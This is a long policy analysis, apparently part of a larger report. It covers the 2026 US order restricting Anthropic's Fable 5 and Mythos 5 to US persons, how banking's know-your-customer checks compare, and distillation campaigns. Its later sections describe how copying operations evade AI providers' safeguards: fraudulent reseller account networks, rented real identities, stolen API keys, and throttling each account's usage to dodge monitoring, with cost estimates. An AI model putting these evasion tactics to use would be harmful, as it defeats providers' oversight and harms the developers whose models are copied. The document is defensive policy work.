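The second ground matches the government's stated concern. Lutnick wrote that foreign military intelligence might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But the regulation covers a short list of countries, while the order also applied to Britons and Canadians. BIS has often sent chip companies similar private letters about specific customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called this letter's breadth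 unprecedented.

The order applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country. For example, an engineer in California who shows a secret chip design to a French colleague may have exported it to France.

The main objection to the order is that Anthropic's users never receive any technology. They send a question and get an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers. The order therefore conflicted with BIS's long-standing position that remote access was not an export. The House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act suggests that its members thought BIS had no power over remote access.

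The government could reply that access to a model is nearly as good as possession, because a user can copy the model from its answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply weak. Engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the deemed export rule does not cover that version. If the possibility of laborious copying does not make sharing ordinary software a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make giving access to a model one.

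Rozenshtein also discusses the argument that some of the models' answers are controlled technology. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and working attack code might count. This argument seems better than the one about distillation, because the user actually receives the code. However, it would justify controls on dangerous answers, but not obviously on helping a foreigner with a spreadsheet. To defend the whole order, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

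No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

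Four members of the House also asked Lutnick, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), whether his department had followed the consultation process that the 2018 Act requires before such controls. In his June 26 letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements again. Other AI companies therefore can't rule out a similar order, and no court has ruled on whether one would be lawful.

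### Permanent residents

Early accounts differed on whether the order covered green-card holders, who are permanent residents of the United States but not citizens. Anthropic's statement referred to "any foreign national". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, wrote that the ban covered the company's "non-citizen employees", which would include green-card holders. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* reported in its headline that a scientist had lost access because he was not American, but the article said that a co-founder with a green card was exempt.

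The letter restricted access for any "foreign person". The statutory definition of that term, reproduced on the trade-law site CustomsMobile, excludes citizens, lawful permanent residents and certain "protected individuals". Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for the university's researchers, says the protected group includes refugees and people with asylum. It adds that people often use "foreign national" to mean "foreign person", which probably explains the confusion about whom the order covered.

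So the order did not cover permanent residents, and it was not strictly about nationality. A German engineer could legally use Fable 5 with a green card but not on a temporary work visa. A credential showing only German nationality would not distinguish these cases, so Desai's nationality credential would have proved the wrong thing for millions of people. Anthropic needed to know whether each user was what export lawyers call a US person, which is a yes-or-no question about citizenship or immigration status.

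### Proving citizenship with American documents

US citizens can prove their status with a passport and permanent residents with a green card, while refugees and people with asylum have other papers. A birth certificate is proof of citizenship for most people born in the country, but it has no photo, so it can't show that the person holding it is the one it names.

Driving licences are the documents Americans are most likely to carry, but most states' licences don't show citizenship, as Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* points out. The signature on a mobile licence can't prove citizenship if the state didn't include it.

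A foreign document also doesn't show that somebody is ineligible. A woman with both American and British passports might upload the British one. If Anthropic refused everyone who uploaded a foreign passport, it would wrongly shut her out, along with every green-card holder who uploaded one.

A national digital ID could solve this part of the problem well. The US government knows who its citizens and permanent residents are, so it could issue a credential that showed whether someone was a US person and revealed nothing else. Anthropic would not have to learn that a user was a refugee, or keep a copy of anyone's passport. But the government would have to include US-person status in the ID. An ID with only a name, date of birth and address would have been no more useful on June 12 than a driving licence.

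Gizmodo reported that Anthropic updated its privacy terms on June 8, four days before the order and one day before it released the models. The new terms, due to take effect on July 8, said users might have to upload an ID in certain circumstances. Some users connected this to the order, even though the terms predated it, and thought Anthropic was preparing a citizenship check. An Anthropic engineer said the change had nothing to do with Fable or Mythos, and the company's ID checks had already begun in April.

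### Less than five hours

Anthropic had about four hours and 40 minutes between receiving the letter and taking the models offline. The company said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million of them had held a suitable digital ID and had all tried to present it before the shutdown, Anthropic would have had to process about 6,000 credentials every second. Many users would have been asleep, and others would not have read the email.

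The order also applied as soon as it arrived, so Anthropic could not lawfully have let foreigners continue while it waited for everyone to respond. To avoid any interruption, it would have needed to already have a record of its users' status. It could then have taken minutes to block every account not confirmed as eligible. But before June 12 no rule required Anthropic to collect this information, and asking millions of people for proof of their immigration status without a reason would have been unpopular.

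A more realistic plan would have been to switch the models off and then readmit people as they proved they were eligible. The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, long enough to make this worthwhile. If most Americans had held a suitable credential and Anthropic's systems had already been able to accept it, individual subscribers might have regained access within a day or two.

Anthropic's contractor was already checking passports, so the company could have reopened Fable 5, though more slowly, to people who showed an American one. Anthropic did not do this, and did not explain why in its published account. It may have expected its talks with the government to succeed before such a system was ready. A passport-only rule would also have excluded many eligible Americans, and Anthropic would still have had to deal with its business customers.

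None of this would have helped people abroad who were not US persons. A reliable digital ID would only have shown that a dentist in Madrid was Spanish, and Anthropic would have had to refuse her access.

### Employees Anthropic never meets

Suppose a bank in Chicago has built an internal tool on Fable 5. Five thousand employees use it, 200 of whom are on temporary visas, and every request reaches Anthropic through the same API key. Anthropic can check that the bank is a real American company and that the person who signed the contract is a citizen, but it can't tell which requests come from the employees on visas.

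The bank is in a much better position. American employers have to record whether each new employee is a citizen, a permanent resident or someone with temporary permission to work, so the bank would learn little about its own staff from a digital ID. The ID would be more useful for contractors, because other companies employ them. Using this information to control access is harder, because the bank would have to connect its personnel records to the tool's login and block 200 people without breaking any other system that uses the same key.

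Some requests have no obvious user. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that the restriction could apply to automated agents and to any system that passes prompts or code to the models. If a bank's program runs at night and sends a report to a team in Chicago and Toronto, no user logs in, so the bank can't check nationality at login. It would have to decide who was allowed to read the report.

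Anthropic could have made the bank responsible for all this by contract, but it would have had to trust the bank to comply, and Anthropic faced the penalties threatened in the letter. Accepting such promises from thousands of companies in one evening would have been risky. An American address was not enough either, since a company like Legion could have staff working in Canada.

When the government restored access to Mythos 5, its June 26 letter exempted the approved organisations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff, so nobody had to sort employees by nationality. The government had evidently decided that it could trust a known organisation to control its own people. For this kind of customer, that trust is probably a better basis for access than nationality.

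Several weeks before the order, the government had asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and Anthropic quickly did so, a source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan. A provider can block a named organisation by changing one account, without identifying any of the people who work there.

### Access through other companies' clouds

Customers could also reach Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those companies hold the accounts, so Anthropic could not have asked the users for a credential directly. Each cloud provider would have had to run the check itself or pass on a signed answer from the user's wallet. Either option would have required the provider to change its systems and agree with Anthropic on who was responsible for mistakes.

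Anthropic had to handle the three cloud platforms separately even when it was restoring access for everyone. On June 30 it said access through its own services would return on July 1, and promised to re-enable the cloud platforms "as quickly as possible".

Some customers might not have known that they were using a restricted model. Software can be set to request a developer's newest model without naming it, or to switch to a second model when the first is busy. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for such settings and find out whether any of their suppliers still sent requests to Fable 5. No form of personal ID makes it easier to trace which software uses a restricted model.

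### The same order in a country with a nationality credential

In a hypothetical case, Anthropic is based in an EU country where every adult has a digital identity wallet that states their nationality. The government orders the company to immediately restrict a model to citizens and permanent residents.

For citizens, this would be much easier than in the United States. They could approve a request on their phones, and the company would receive a signed answer within seconds. Permanent residents would need further proof, because their wallets would show a foreign nationality. They could use a residence permit if the wallet could hold one. Otherwise, the company would need another way to check them.

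An order that barred only people from certain countries could be harder to apply than a broader one. Suppose it used the American rule, under which a person belongs to the country where they most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. A man who was born in Iran and became a Canadian citizen in 2015 would count as Canadian. If he kept both nationalities, the company could not tell which one counted from a credential that listed them without dates, and it would reach the wrong answer if it saw only his Iranian passport.

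The company would still have to suspend the model on the first evening, unless it had asked users for their nationality in advance. It could readmit individuals much faster, probably starting the next morning. A business customer could ask staff and contractors to present their digital ID wallets when they logged in to its own tools, which is simpler than collecting passports. But it would still have to rebuild those tools to refuse anyone the order barred, and somebody would still have to decide what to do about unattended software. Once cloud providers had built the connections, they could pass on signed answers in a common format.

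With a digital ID, most individual users in the home country could therefore have lost all access only briefly, instead of for almost three weeks. Business customers would have gained much less.

### What the government wanted

The government may not have wanted Anthropic to find a way to keep the models running. According to a Wall Street Journal reporter's post collected by Backlist, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that the ban meant the model could not stay available, and Lutnick answered, "That's the point." This fits the administration's earlier demand that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models.

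If the aim was to take the models off the market, the nationality rule worked because Anthropic couldn't block only the people it covered. With a perfect register of US persons, the company could have complied and kept selling Fable 5 to Americans without fixing the jailbreak, which an American criminal could have used as easily as a foreign one. In that case, the administration might have chosen a different legal tool or required Anthropic to fix the jailbreak before anyone could use the model.

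## What banking's customer checks have achieved

The June order left Anthropic to work out how to tell its customers apart. Banks have had a standard procedure for checking their customers for decades, and Egan and Heim modeled their cloud scheme on it. Investigators use the reports banks send them, but researchers have found no evidence that money laundering has declined. Digital ID has made the first step of the procedure much cheaper but has helped less with the later ones.

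### From opening an account to a fine

The main American law against money laundering is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Under this and related laws, a US bank goes through these steps:

1. Identification: the bank collects at least a name, date of birth, address and identification number, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, which bank examiners use. It can verify them with a document or by other means. The regulation on the government's eCFR site mentions public databases and references from other banks.
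2. Risk rating: the bank judges how likely the customer is to launder money, and investigates riskier customers more closely. If the customer is a company, the bank also has to identify its beneficial owners.
3. Sanctions screening: the bank compares the customer's name with official lists of people and organisations it may not serve. Many matches are coincidences, so staff compare birth dates and other details.
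4. Continuing monitoring: the bank watches for transactions that don't fit what it knows about the customer. It also has to report anyone who pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in a day.
5. Suspicious activity report: if a transaction of $5,000 or more looks suspicious, the bank reports it to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. It may not tell the customer.
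6. Penalties: regulators examine the bank regularly and can fine it if its checks are inadequate.

For the first step, FinCEN asks in its guidance that a bank have a "reasonable belief", not certainty, that it knows who the customer is, and stresses that identification is only one part of the programme. A bank must also have a plan for people who lack a current photo ID, whereas OpenAI makes no exceptions to its ID process.

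From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the reporting rules and few banks complied, according to Egan and Heim. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports and in customers' attempts to avoid them.

Fines are now much larger, but they have not made banks reliable. Levi's *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences* (2020) puts the worldwide total for 2008 to 2019 at $36 billion. *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that US regulators cited about 23% of the banks they supervised for violations each year from 2015 to 2018, though few of those violations involved weaknesses in a bank's overall programme.

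### How much criminal money the checks stop

The best-known estimate comes from *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011), by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, which combined the results of earlier studies. Its best estimate was that crime brought in $2.1 trillion in 2009, of which $1.6 trillion was available for laundering through the financial system. It estimated that authorities seized or froze much less than 1% of the laundered money, probably about 0.2%, which would be roughly $3 billion.

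These numbers are very uncertain. The range for the laundered amount was 2.1% to 4% of the world's GDP, or about $1.2 trillion to $2.4 trillion. UNODC warned that all the methods had biases or missing information.

Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, used similar figures to argue that the policy had failed. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), he estimated that authorities intercept about $3 billion of $3 trillion in criminal funds a year, or 0.1%, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. Pol admitted that the data were too poor for a definitive finding, but a better estimate would have to be far higher to change the conclusion. His article *Ron Pol details his research* also cites a rate of 1.1% from Europol, the EU's police agency, which would still leave criminals with almost 99% of the money.

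The weak point in Pol's argument is that it judges the checks by what they recover. A shop that spends more on locks than it gets back from burglars may still have bought good locks. Moneyness' *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023), a blog post, illustrates this with cocaine traffickers who hired couriers to carry cash from the Netherlands to Colombia. A typical package was €300,000, hidden in a suitcase. The costs included:

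- 3% to change small banknotes into €500 notes
- 2% to 3% for the courier
- 0.5% for the plane ticket

Including lost shipments and the organisers' pay and profits, the total cost was usually 10% to 15%, or €30,000 to €45,000 per package. Sending the money through a bank might have cost 0.5%, or €1,500. The blog calls the difference a tax on crime, which the traffickers pay even if the police never find any of the suitcases.

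This is a good argument against relying on seizure rates, but weak evidence that the tax is widespread. The figures come from six police investigations of people who smuggled cash, so they can't show how many other traffickers used a bank. One commenter on the post pointed out that most of the fees went to other criminals.

Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, looked for signs of such a tax and found no evidence that laundering had become more difficult or expensive. They did find evidence that the system helps enforce the law against criminal enterprises. Sharman (2025), in *The Sixth Bahamas Conference on Financial Crime*, reports that their paper also suggests much drug money never needs laundering, because dealers spend the cash on new stock and everyday expenses. One objection at that conference was that nobody knows what the world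 would be like without the checks.

*No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) partly answers this objection. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the international body that sets the standards, reviews each country about once every ten years. It fixes the order well in advance, so the timing of a review depends little on what is happening to crime in the country. Countries make more than 85% of their improvements in the three years around a review, so comparing countries under review with the rest shows roughly what stricter rules do.

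One study found that countries detected 31% more money laundering cases after a review. It found no measurable effect on drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption or fraud over the next four years. International trade fell by 3.7%, while foreign direct investment rose by 8.1%.

The checks may have reduced crime even though no effect was found, because crime data are noisy and four years may be too short for an effect to show. Better enforcement can also uncover crimes that would otherwise have stayed hidden, which would offset a real fall in the statistics. Still, the best available evidence suggests that the checks are much better at catching launderers than at reducing the crimes that produce the money.

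### Who reads the reports

Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports in the 2025 fiscal year, or about 72,000 reports a day, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

Investigators used FinCEN's own system to open only about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). One reason is that the $10,000 reporting threshold has not changed since 1972. If it had risen with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports.

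The reports that investigators do read can be valuable. In GAO's survey of six federal agencies, more than 72% of staff had used reports from banks in their investigations. FinCEN found that 88.6% of the tax service's criminal investigations in 2025 involved a main suspect who was already in at least one report, but only 11.7% began with a report. Investigators therefore use the database mostly to look up people they already suspect.

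Banks rarely find out which of their reports helped. Law enforcement agencies usually don't keep track, according to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), so FinCEN can't tell the banks. A bank risks a fine if it misses a launderer but loses little by filing an unnecessary report, and without feedback it has no good way to learn which reports are useful. This leads to what Sharman calls defensive or junk reporting.

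An AI company could easily produce a similar flood of reports. If a company with 800 million users reported one in 1,000 of them each year, it would send 800,000 reports, a sixth of the number of suspicious activity reports that the entire US financial system files.

### The cost to banks and their customers

Estimates of the worldwide cost of compliance range from $200 billion to $400 billion a year, according to Fracassi and colleagues. The 11 American banks that GAO studied spent between $14,000 and $21 million each in 2018. This was about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks, but less than 1% at each of the three largest. On average, the banks spent 29% of the money on verifying customers' identities and 28% on reporting.

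Customer checks harm some customers more than they harm banks. Regulators told banks to judge risky customers individually, but also threatened to fine them for keeping customers who were too risky. Sharman describes how banks responded by cutting off entire groups, such as businesses that send migrants' wages home, a practice called de-risking. It also affects individuals and charities, and Levi notes that the authorities seldom link these account closures to any reduction in crime.

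A bank can have a financial reason to do this. Suppose it earns $200 a year from each customer in some group, and one customer in 10,000 will lead to a $5 million fine. The expected fine is $500 per customer, so the bank makes more money by closing all 10,000 accounts, although 9,999 of the customers are harmless. Better identity proofing doesn't change this calculation, because the bank already knows the customers' names but not which of them will break the law.

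AI companies would face the same incentive if a government fined them heavily for serving prohibited customers but didn't penalize them for refusing eligible ones. The Russian passport holders who lost access to Claude in October may have experienced something similar, although Anthropic has not explained those bans.

US regulators are now trying to reduce the burden. FinCEN (2026) proposed in April to judge banks by how well their programmes work rather than by technical compliance. Under the proposal, once a bank had set up its programme properly, regulators could take certain actions against it only for the most serious failures. The Federal Reserve proposed similar rules in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

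A further proposal in November would confirm that banks don't have to re-identify a company's beneficial owners each time the company opens another account, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026). It would also specify what information banks must collect about each owner. The government is therefore loosening banking checks while considering similar ones for AI.

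### What digital ID changed

Before Aadhaar, opening a bank account in India usually meant taking copies of identity and address documents to a branch, where staff checked and filed them. This could take days. With an Aadhaar-based check, the customer gives their Aadhaar number and confirms it with a fingerprint or a one-time code. The Aadhaar authority then sends the bank the customer's name, address, date of birth and photo, so the check itself takes minutes at most.

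The savings were large, but it is hard to say how large. In 2023 the World Bank repeated an industry estimate that the cost of signing up a customer had fallen from $23 to $0.10. It also reported that banks using electronic checks had cut their compliance cost from $0.12 to $0.06. These figures clearly measure different things. The first probably compares the whole paper process, including staff time, with little more than the price of an electronic query.

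In Sweden, banks issue BankID themselves. Someone who already has it can become a customer of another bank from home within minutes, because the new bank relies on the first bank's identity check.

Fraud continued in Sweden and India, but much of it moved away from forged documents. Swedish scammers phone people, pretend to be their bank and persuade them to approve a login with BankID. BankID now has users scan a constantly changing code on the screen where they are logging in, which makes it harder for a scammer elsewhere to use the victim's approval. This doesn't help if the scammer persuades the victim to send the money themselves. In India, criminals have copied fingerprints to withdraw money through Aadhaar-linked payments, and they rent accounts from people who passed the check under their own names.

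The rented accounts matter most for AI, where they may be harder to detect. A bank can notice that a student's account has suddenly received $50,000, but an AI provider may see only chemistry questions that a student could plausibly ask.

Digital ID also can't make the whole procedure cheap. If it had made identity verification free for the 11 banks in GAO's study, 71% of their compliance costs would have remained. It can help with sanctions screening too, since a reliable date of birth quickly rules out people who share a name with someone on the list. But a bank still has to assess risk, monitor transactions and write reports.

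### The EU rules from July 2027

The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation applies from July 10, 2027. It replaces many national rules with a single set for banks and other covered businesses, such as estate agents and cryptocurrency firms. AI companies and cloud providers aren't covered.

The regulation lets a bank verify a person with either an identity document or a digital ID that meets the EU's substantial or high assurance level. The EU wallet will qualify. OpenAI and Anthropic currently refuse digital IDs, including those the EU considers good enough for opening a bank account.

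The regulation treats a digital ID as a better way to verify a customer's identity, but it still requires banks to understand what the account is for and to keep monitoring it.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

| | Bank | AI company | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it sees | Amount, time, sender and recipient | The request and the answer | Chip-hours and basic technical data |
| What counts as suspicious | Offences defined in law, with fixed reporting thresholds | Each company's own policy | Export rules for some customers, otherwise the provider's own policy |
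| What it can do afterwards | Freeze the money and sometimes return it | Close the account, but not take back an answer | Stop a training run before it finishes |
| Where reports go | A government bureau with a searchable database | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Number of firms | About 335,000 businesses and others file reports in the US | A few frontier developers, plus resellers | A few large providers, plus many smaller data centres |

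AI companies are in some ways better informed than banks. A bank can see that a customer paid a supplier $9,000 but not whether the invoice was genuine, while an AI company can read what the customer asked for. This helps when the request reveals harmful intent, such as a plan to poison a water supply, but much less when the request is to find security holes, because attackers and defenders use the same words.

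Banks also agree on what they are looking for. Laundering is a crime, the law lists the offences that produce dirty money, and all banks use the same $10,000 threshold for cash. AI companies have no such threshold for questions about viruses or software flaws. BlueDot suggests that they build a risk profile of each customer to decide what is suspicious, but two companies could reasonably build very different profiles.

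Sharman describes a consultation in which thousands of compliance specialists asked the authorities to be more precise about what the checks were for. Catching launderers and keeping dirty money out of banks are different goals. A bank that closes a suspicious account keeps the money out, but it may also warn the customer and make them harder to catch. An AI company has the same choice between banning a suspected attacker at once and watching them for long enough to help the police.

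### Stopping the harm in time

Banks are most effective after a crime has happened. FinCEN runs a programme that asks foreign authorities to freeze money stolen through online fraud. In the 2025 fiscal year, victims and their banks reported losses of $362.6 million to it. According to FinCEN, the programme's partners froze half of this money, and about a quarter of the total went back to the victims.

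An AI company has no similar remedy once its model has written working attack code and the user has saved it. It therefore has to make more of its decisions before the model answers, which means refusing more people on suspicion alone. Copying a model is an exception, because closing the accounts halfway through still prevents much of the damage.

Cloud providers are closer to banks in this respect. If a developer needs 90 days to train a model and the provider discovers on day 30 who is really paying, it can stop the run. The developer may have saved a partly trained model, but would need to get the other 60 days of compute elsewhere.

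### Sharing information about suspects

American police can ask financial institutions, through FinCEN, whether a suspect has an account. In fiscal 2025 they made 1,065 such requests about 6,883 suspects, which produced 64,259 positive responses. AI companies have no shared system like this. If they built one, a digital ID would make the matches more accurate, because many people share a name.

US law also allows financial institutions to share suspicions with each other. More than 7,200 have registered to do so, but only about 65,480 suspicious activity reports in 2025, or 1.4% of the total, mentioned such sharing. In Europe, a new provision lets banks share customer information but also holds them to strict data protection rules. According to Sharman's summary of a paper by Wegner, Wegner expects cautious banks to share very little as a result. The experience of banks suggests that allowing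 cloud providers to share information would not be enough to catch a training run split among several of them. The government would probably have to require sharing.

### The cost of going elsewhere

The Dutch traffickers paid 10% to 15% because carrying cash across an ocean is slow and risky. Someone who wants to avoid an AI company's identity check can download an open-weight model and rent enough chips to run it for an evening for perhaps $80. The main drawback is that the model is weaker. An identity check on a frontier model is therefore a large obstacle to tasks that only the best models can do, but almost no obstacle to anything an open model does well.

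This tax also shrinks with time. Moving €300,000 in cash is about as awkward this year as last year, whereas open models keep improving. A company that checks users of a particular capability may give defenders a year to fix their systems, but it shouldn't expect the check to keep attackers from getting that capability permanently. BlueDot suggests that companies could relax the checks once society has adapted and the capability is no longer dangerous.

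### Where AI companies have it easier

A government would have far fewer firms to supervise in AI and cloud computing than in finance. Regulators can't study each of the 335,000 financial institutions and other filers closely, but they could station staff at every frontier AI company and large cloud provider. Resellers weaken this advantage, because each one adds another business that has to know its customers.

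AI companies also have a stronger interest than banks in catching one kind of bad customer, the competitor who uses fake accounts to copy a model. Copying harms the company that made the model, so the company has good reason to look for these accounts even without the threat of a fine. A launderer's deposits are profitable for a bank until somebody finds out, which may be one reason large banks have so often failed to meet their obligations. Rules and penalties would matter most for customers who harm somebody else, such as an attacker who pays for a subscription and uses it to break into a hospital's computers, because AI companies don't have the same incentive to catch them.

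Finally, governments could decide in advance how to tell whether the checks work. Pol complains that the campaign against money laundering has lacked specific, measurable goals for reducing crime since it began in 1990. For AI, a government could introduce identity checks for one risky capability at a time, in an order fixed beforehand, and require companies to count confirmed cases of misuse before and after. It could then compare capabilities much as Fracassi and colleagues compared countries.

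## False accounts, borrowed identities and shell companies

People who rent out their bank accounts pass the bank's identity check honestly, because they show their own ID. The same thing can happen at an AI company or cloud provider. The check establishes that applicants are who they say they are, but not who will use the account afterwards or who will get the answers. The wrong user can get in as:

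- an invented person, whose documents are fake
- a borrower, who uses an account that a real person opened and then lent or sold
- a hidden owner, who controls a real company but doesn't appear in its papers
- a hidden customer, who buys access from a reseller and never deals with the provider

An invented person gets through only if the identity check fails, but someone using a borrowed identity or a shell company can pass a check that was done correctly, and the provider then serves somebody it meant to refuse.

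### The copying campaigns of 2026

Desai's figures on distillation match those in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Of the 16 million exchanges, Anthropic attributed over 13 million to the Chinese laboratory MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The laboratories got access through resellers that ran large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

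In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, about nine times the February total for three laboratories.

The averages in this table come from dividing Anthropic's figures. The figures for April 22 to June 5 are from a letter Anthropic sent to two US senators, according to the Taiwanese news report *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026).

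| Campaign | Length | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | 1 day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 850 |
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 45 days | over 28.8 million | about 25,000 | about 26 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, requests from its own customers | 10 days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 |

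A programmer working with an AI agent can easily send hundreds of requests a day. A limit of 1,000 requests a day would not have stopped the average Alibaba account even at the peak, and a limit low enough to catch the Moonshot accounts would make the product useless. The February average of under 700 exchanges per account for a whole campaign also suggests that a daily limit would not have stopped the average account. Some accounts may have been much busier than average, though. In February Anthropic said Moonshot had used only hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, or thousands per account.

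Anthropic found the campaigns mainly by looking at many accounts together. Tens of thousands of similar requests across hundreds of accounts are suspicious even if each request is harmless. Some accounts also shared payment methods or sent requests at coordinated times, and technical data sometimes pointed to particular employees of a laboratory.

These are accusations by a company whose competitors would benefit from the copying. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). US security agencies broadly support the accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six Chinese companies, including all three from February, and says the Chinese government probably knew.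 The agencies may have relied partly on the AI companies' own data, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

### Invented people

An account in an invented name costs almost nothing if the provider asks only for an email address. Requiring a photographed document and a selfie raises the cost, but forgers can still get through. Persona, which runs Anthropic's checks, rejected more than 27 million selfies as fraudulent in the first half of 2026 across its clients in many industries, according to *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026). The number of fraudulent selfies it accepted is unknown.

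A digital ID makes it much harder to invent customers. Someone who wanted 20,000 of them would need 20,000 credentials with a valid government signature, and would have to deceive or bribe the issuer to get them. The provider only gets this benefit if it stops accepting proof that is easier to fake, such as photos of ID cards.

Other easy ways to get access have little to do with the user's name. Anthropic said in February that people most often exploited accounts for education, security research and start-ups, and that it had tightened verification for those accounts. A national digital ID doesn't show that somebody is a student or runs a start-up. A university could issue a signed student credential for the same wallet, but that would be a separate project, and the provider would have to decide which universities worldwide to trust.

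### People who lend or sell their identity

In November, sellers in China were advertising Claude accounts registered to residents of Indonesia for 350 to 2,400 yuan (roughly $50 to $340), according to Antipov, who cites the Hong Kong outlet HK01. The price depended on the subscription plan, so the identity alone probably cost less. The sellers didn't guarantee that Anthropic wouldn't ban the account later. In a viral post, a man claimed to have ridden 1,500 kilometres by motorcycle from Bali to Sumatra, paying villagers cash to complete the identity check in person. Nobody has independently confirmed his story, but the advertisements suggest there is a market for real people's identities.

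The villagers in the story would be real people showing their own faces and genuine documents, so better document checks or liveness detection would make no difference.

People who lend their identities may not know what they are helping with. *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, describes a woman in New Zealand convicted on 74 counts of giving a false address. The court soon discharged her from custody because she clearly knew nothing about any other crimes. Her case involved GT Group, which also formed shell companies that others used to launder money for Mexico's Sinaloa cartel. Strong proof of her identity would have led investigators to her, but she couldn't have told them much.

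A digital ID helps somewhat with borrowed identities, mostly by making people more reluctant to lend theirs. Someone who also uses their digital ID for banking and taxes takes a serious risk by handing it over. But if the provider asks for the ID only at sign-up, the owner can approve that one request, keep their phone and sell the account. Asking for the ID again every few weeks would force the buyer to stay in touch with the owner and probably keep paying them, but honest users would have to approve the extra requests too.

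None of this protects against API keys that are stolen rather than lent. In one case from Anthropic's September report, criminals stole a victim's key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account belonged to a real and probably respectable customer throughout.

### What it costs to keep false accounts running

A simple model shows how identity checks and monitoring work together. Suppose somebody wants to keep N accounts running. Each account costs p to obtain, including the identity behind it, and lasts L days on average before the provider bans it. About N/L accounts then need replacing every day, so the daily cost is:

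N × p / L

This example uses N = 3,500, roughly the number of accounts Alibaba used on its busiest day. It assumes, only for illustration, that an invented identity costs $5 and a real person's costs $50, which is near the bottom of the advertised range for Indonesian accounts.

| Identity | Price (p) | Days before a ban (L) | Replacements per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | $5 | 30 | 117 | $583 |
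| Real person | $50 | 30 | 117 | $5,833 |
| Invented | $5 | 3 | 1,167 | $5,833 |
| Real person | $50 | 3 | 1,167 | $58,333 |

Digital ID raises p because the operator has to pay real people instead of inventing them. Monitoring shortens L. Raising p tenfold or cutting L to a tenth would each make the network ten times as expensive, and doing both would make it 100 times as expensive.

This still might not stop a large laboratory. At 3 million exchanges a day, $58,333 a day is about two cents per exchange. Over 90 days the total would be $5.25 million, less than 4% of the cost of the $139 million training run in the earlier cloud compute example. A small reseller that sells access at a fraction of the official price would have much more trouble paying it.

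The operator may find it harder to recruit enough people than to pay them. With a ban every three days, the network would use up 105,000 identities in 90 days. If the provider could recognise banned people who came back, for example by requiring a credential that each person can hold only once, the operator would need 105,000 different people. The price would probably rise as the operator ran out of people willing to lend their identity for $50.

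To shorten L, the NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI companies to look for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and individual accounts with as much traffic as a large company. They also want AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers to compare the activity they see, because the copying campaigns spread their requests over several providers.

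An operator can respond by using each account less, so that it looks more like an ordinary customer's. If it still wants 3 million exchanges a day but sends only 50 through each account, it needs 60,000 accounts. If each account lasts 30 days, they cost $10,000 a day at $5 each and $100,000 a day at $50 each. Cheaper identities therefore make monitoring cheaper to evade. This is probably the best argument for using stronger identity checks against copying, even though monitoring has so far done more than identity checks to counter it.

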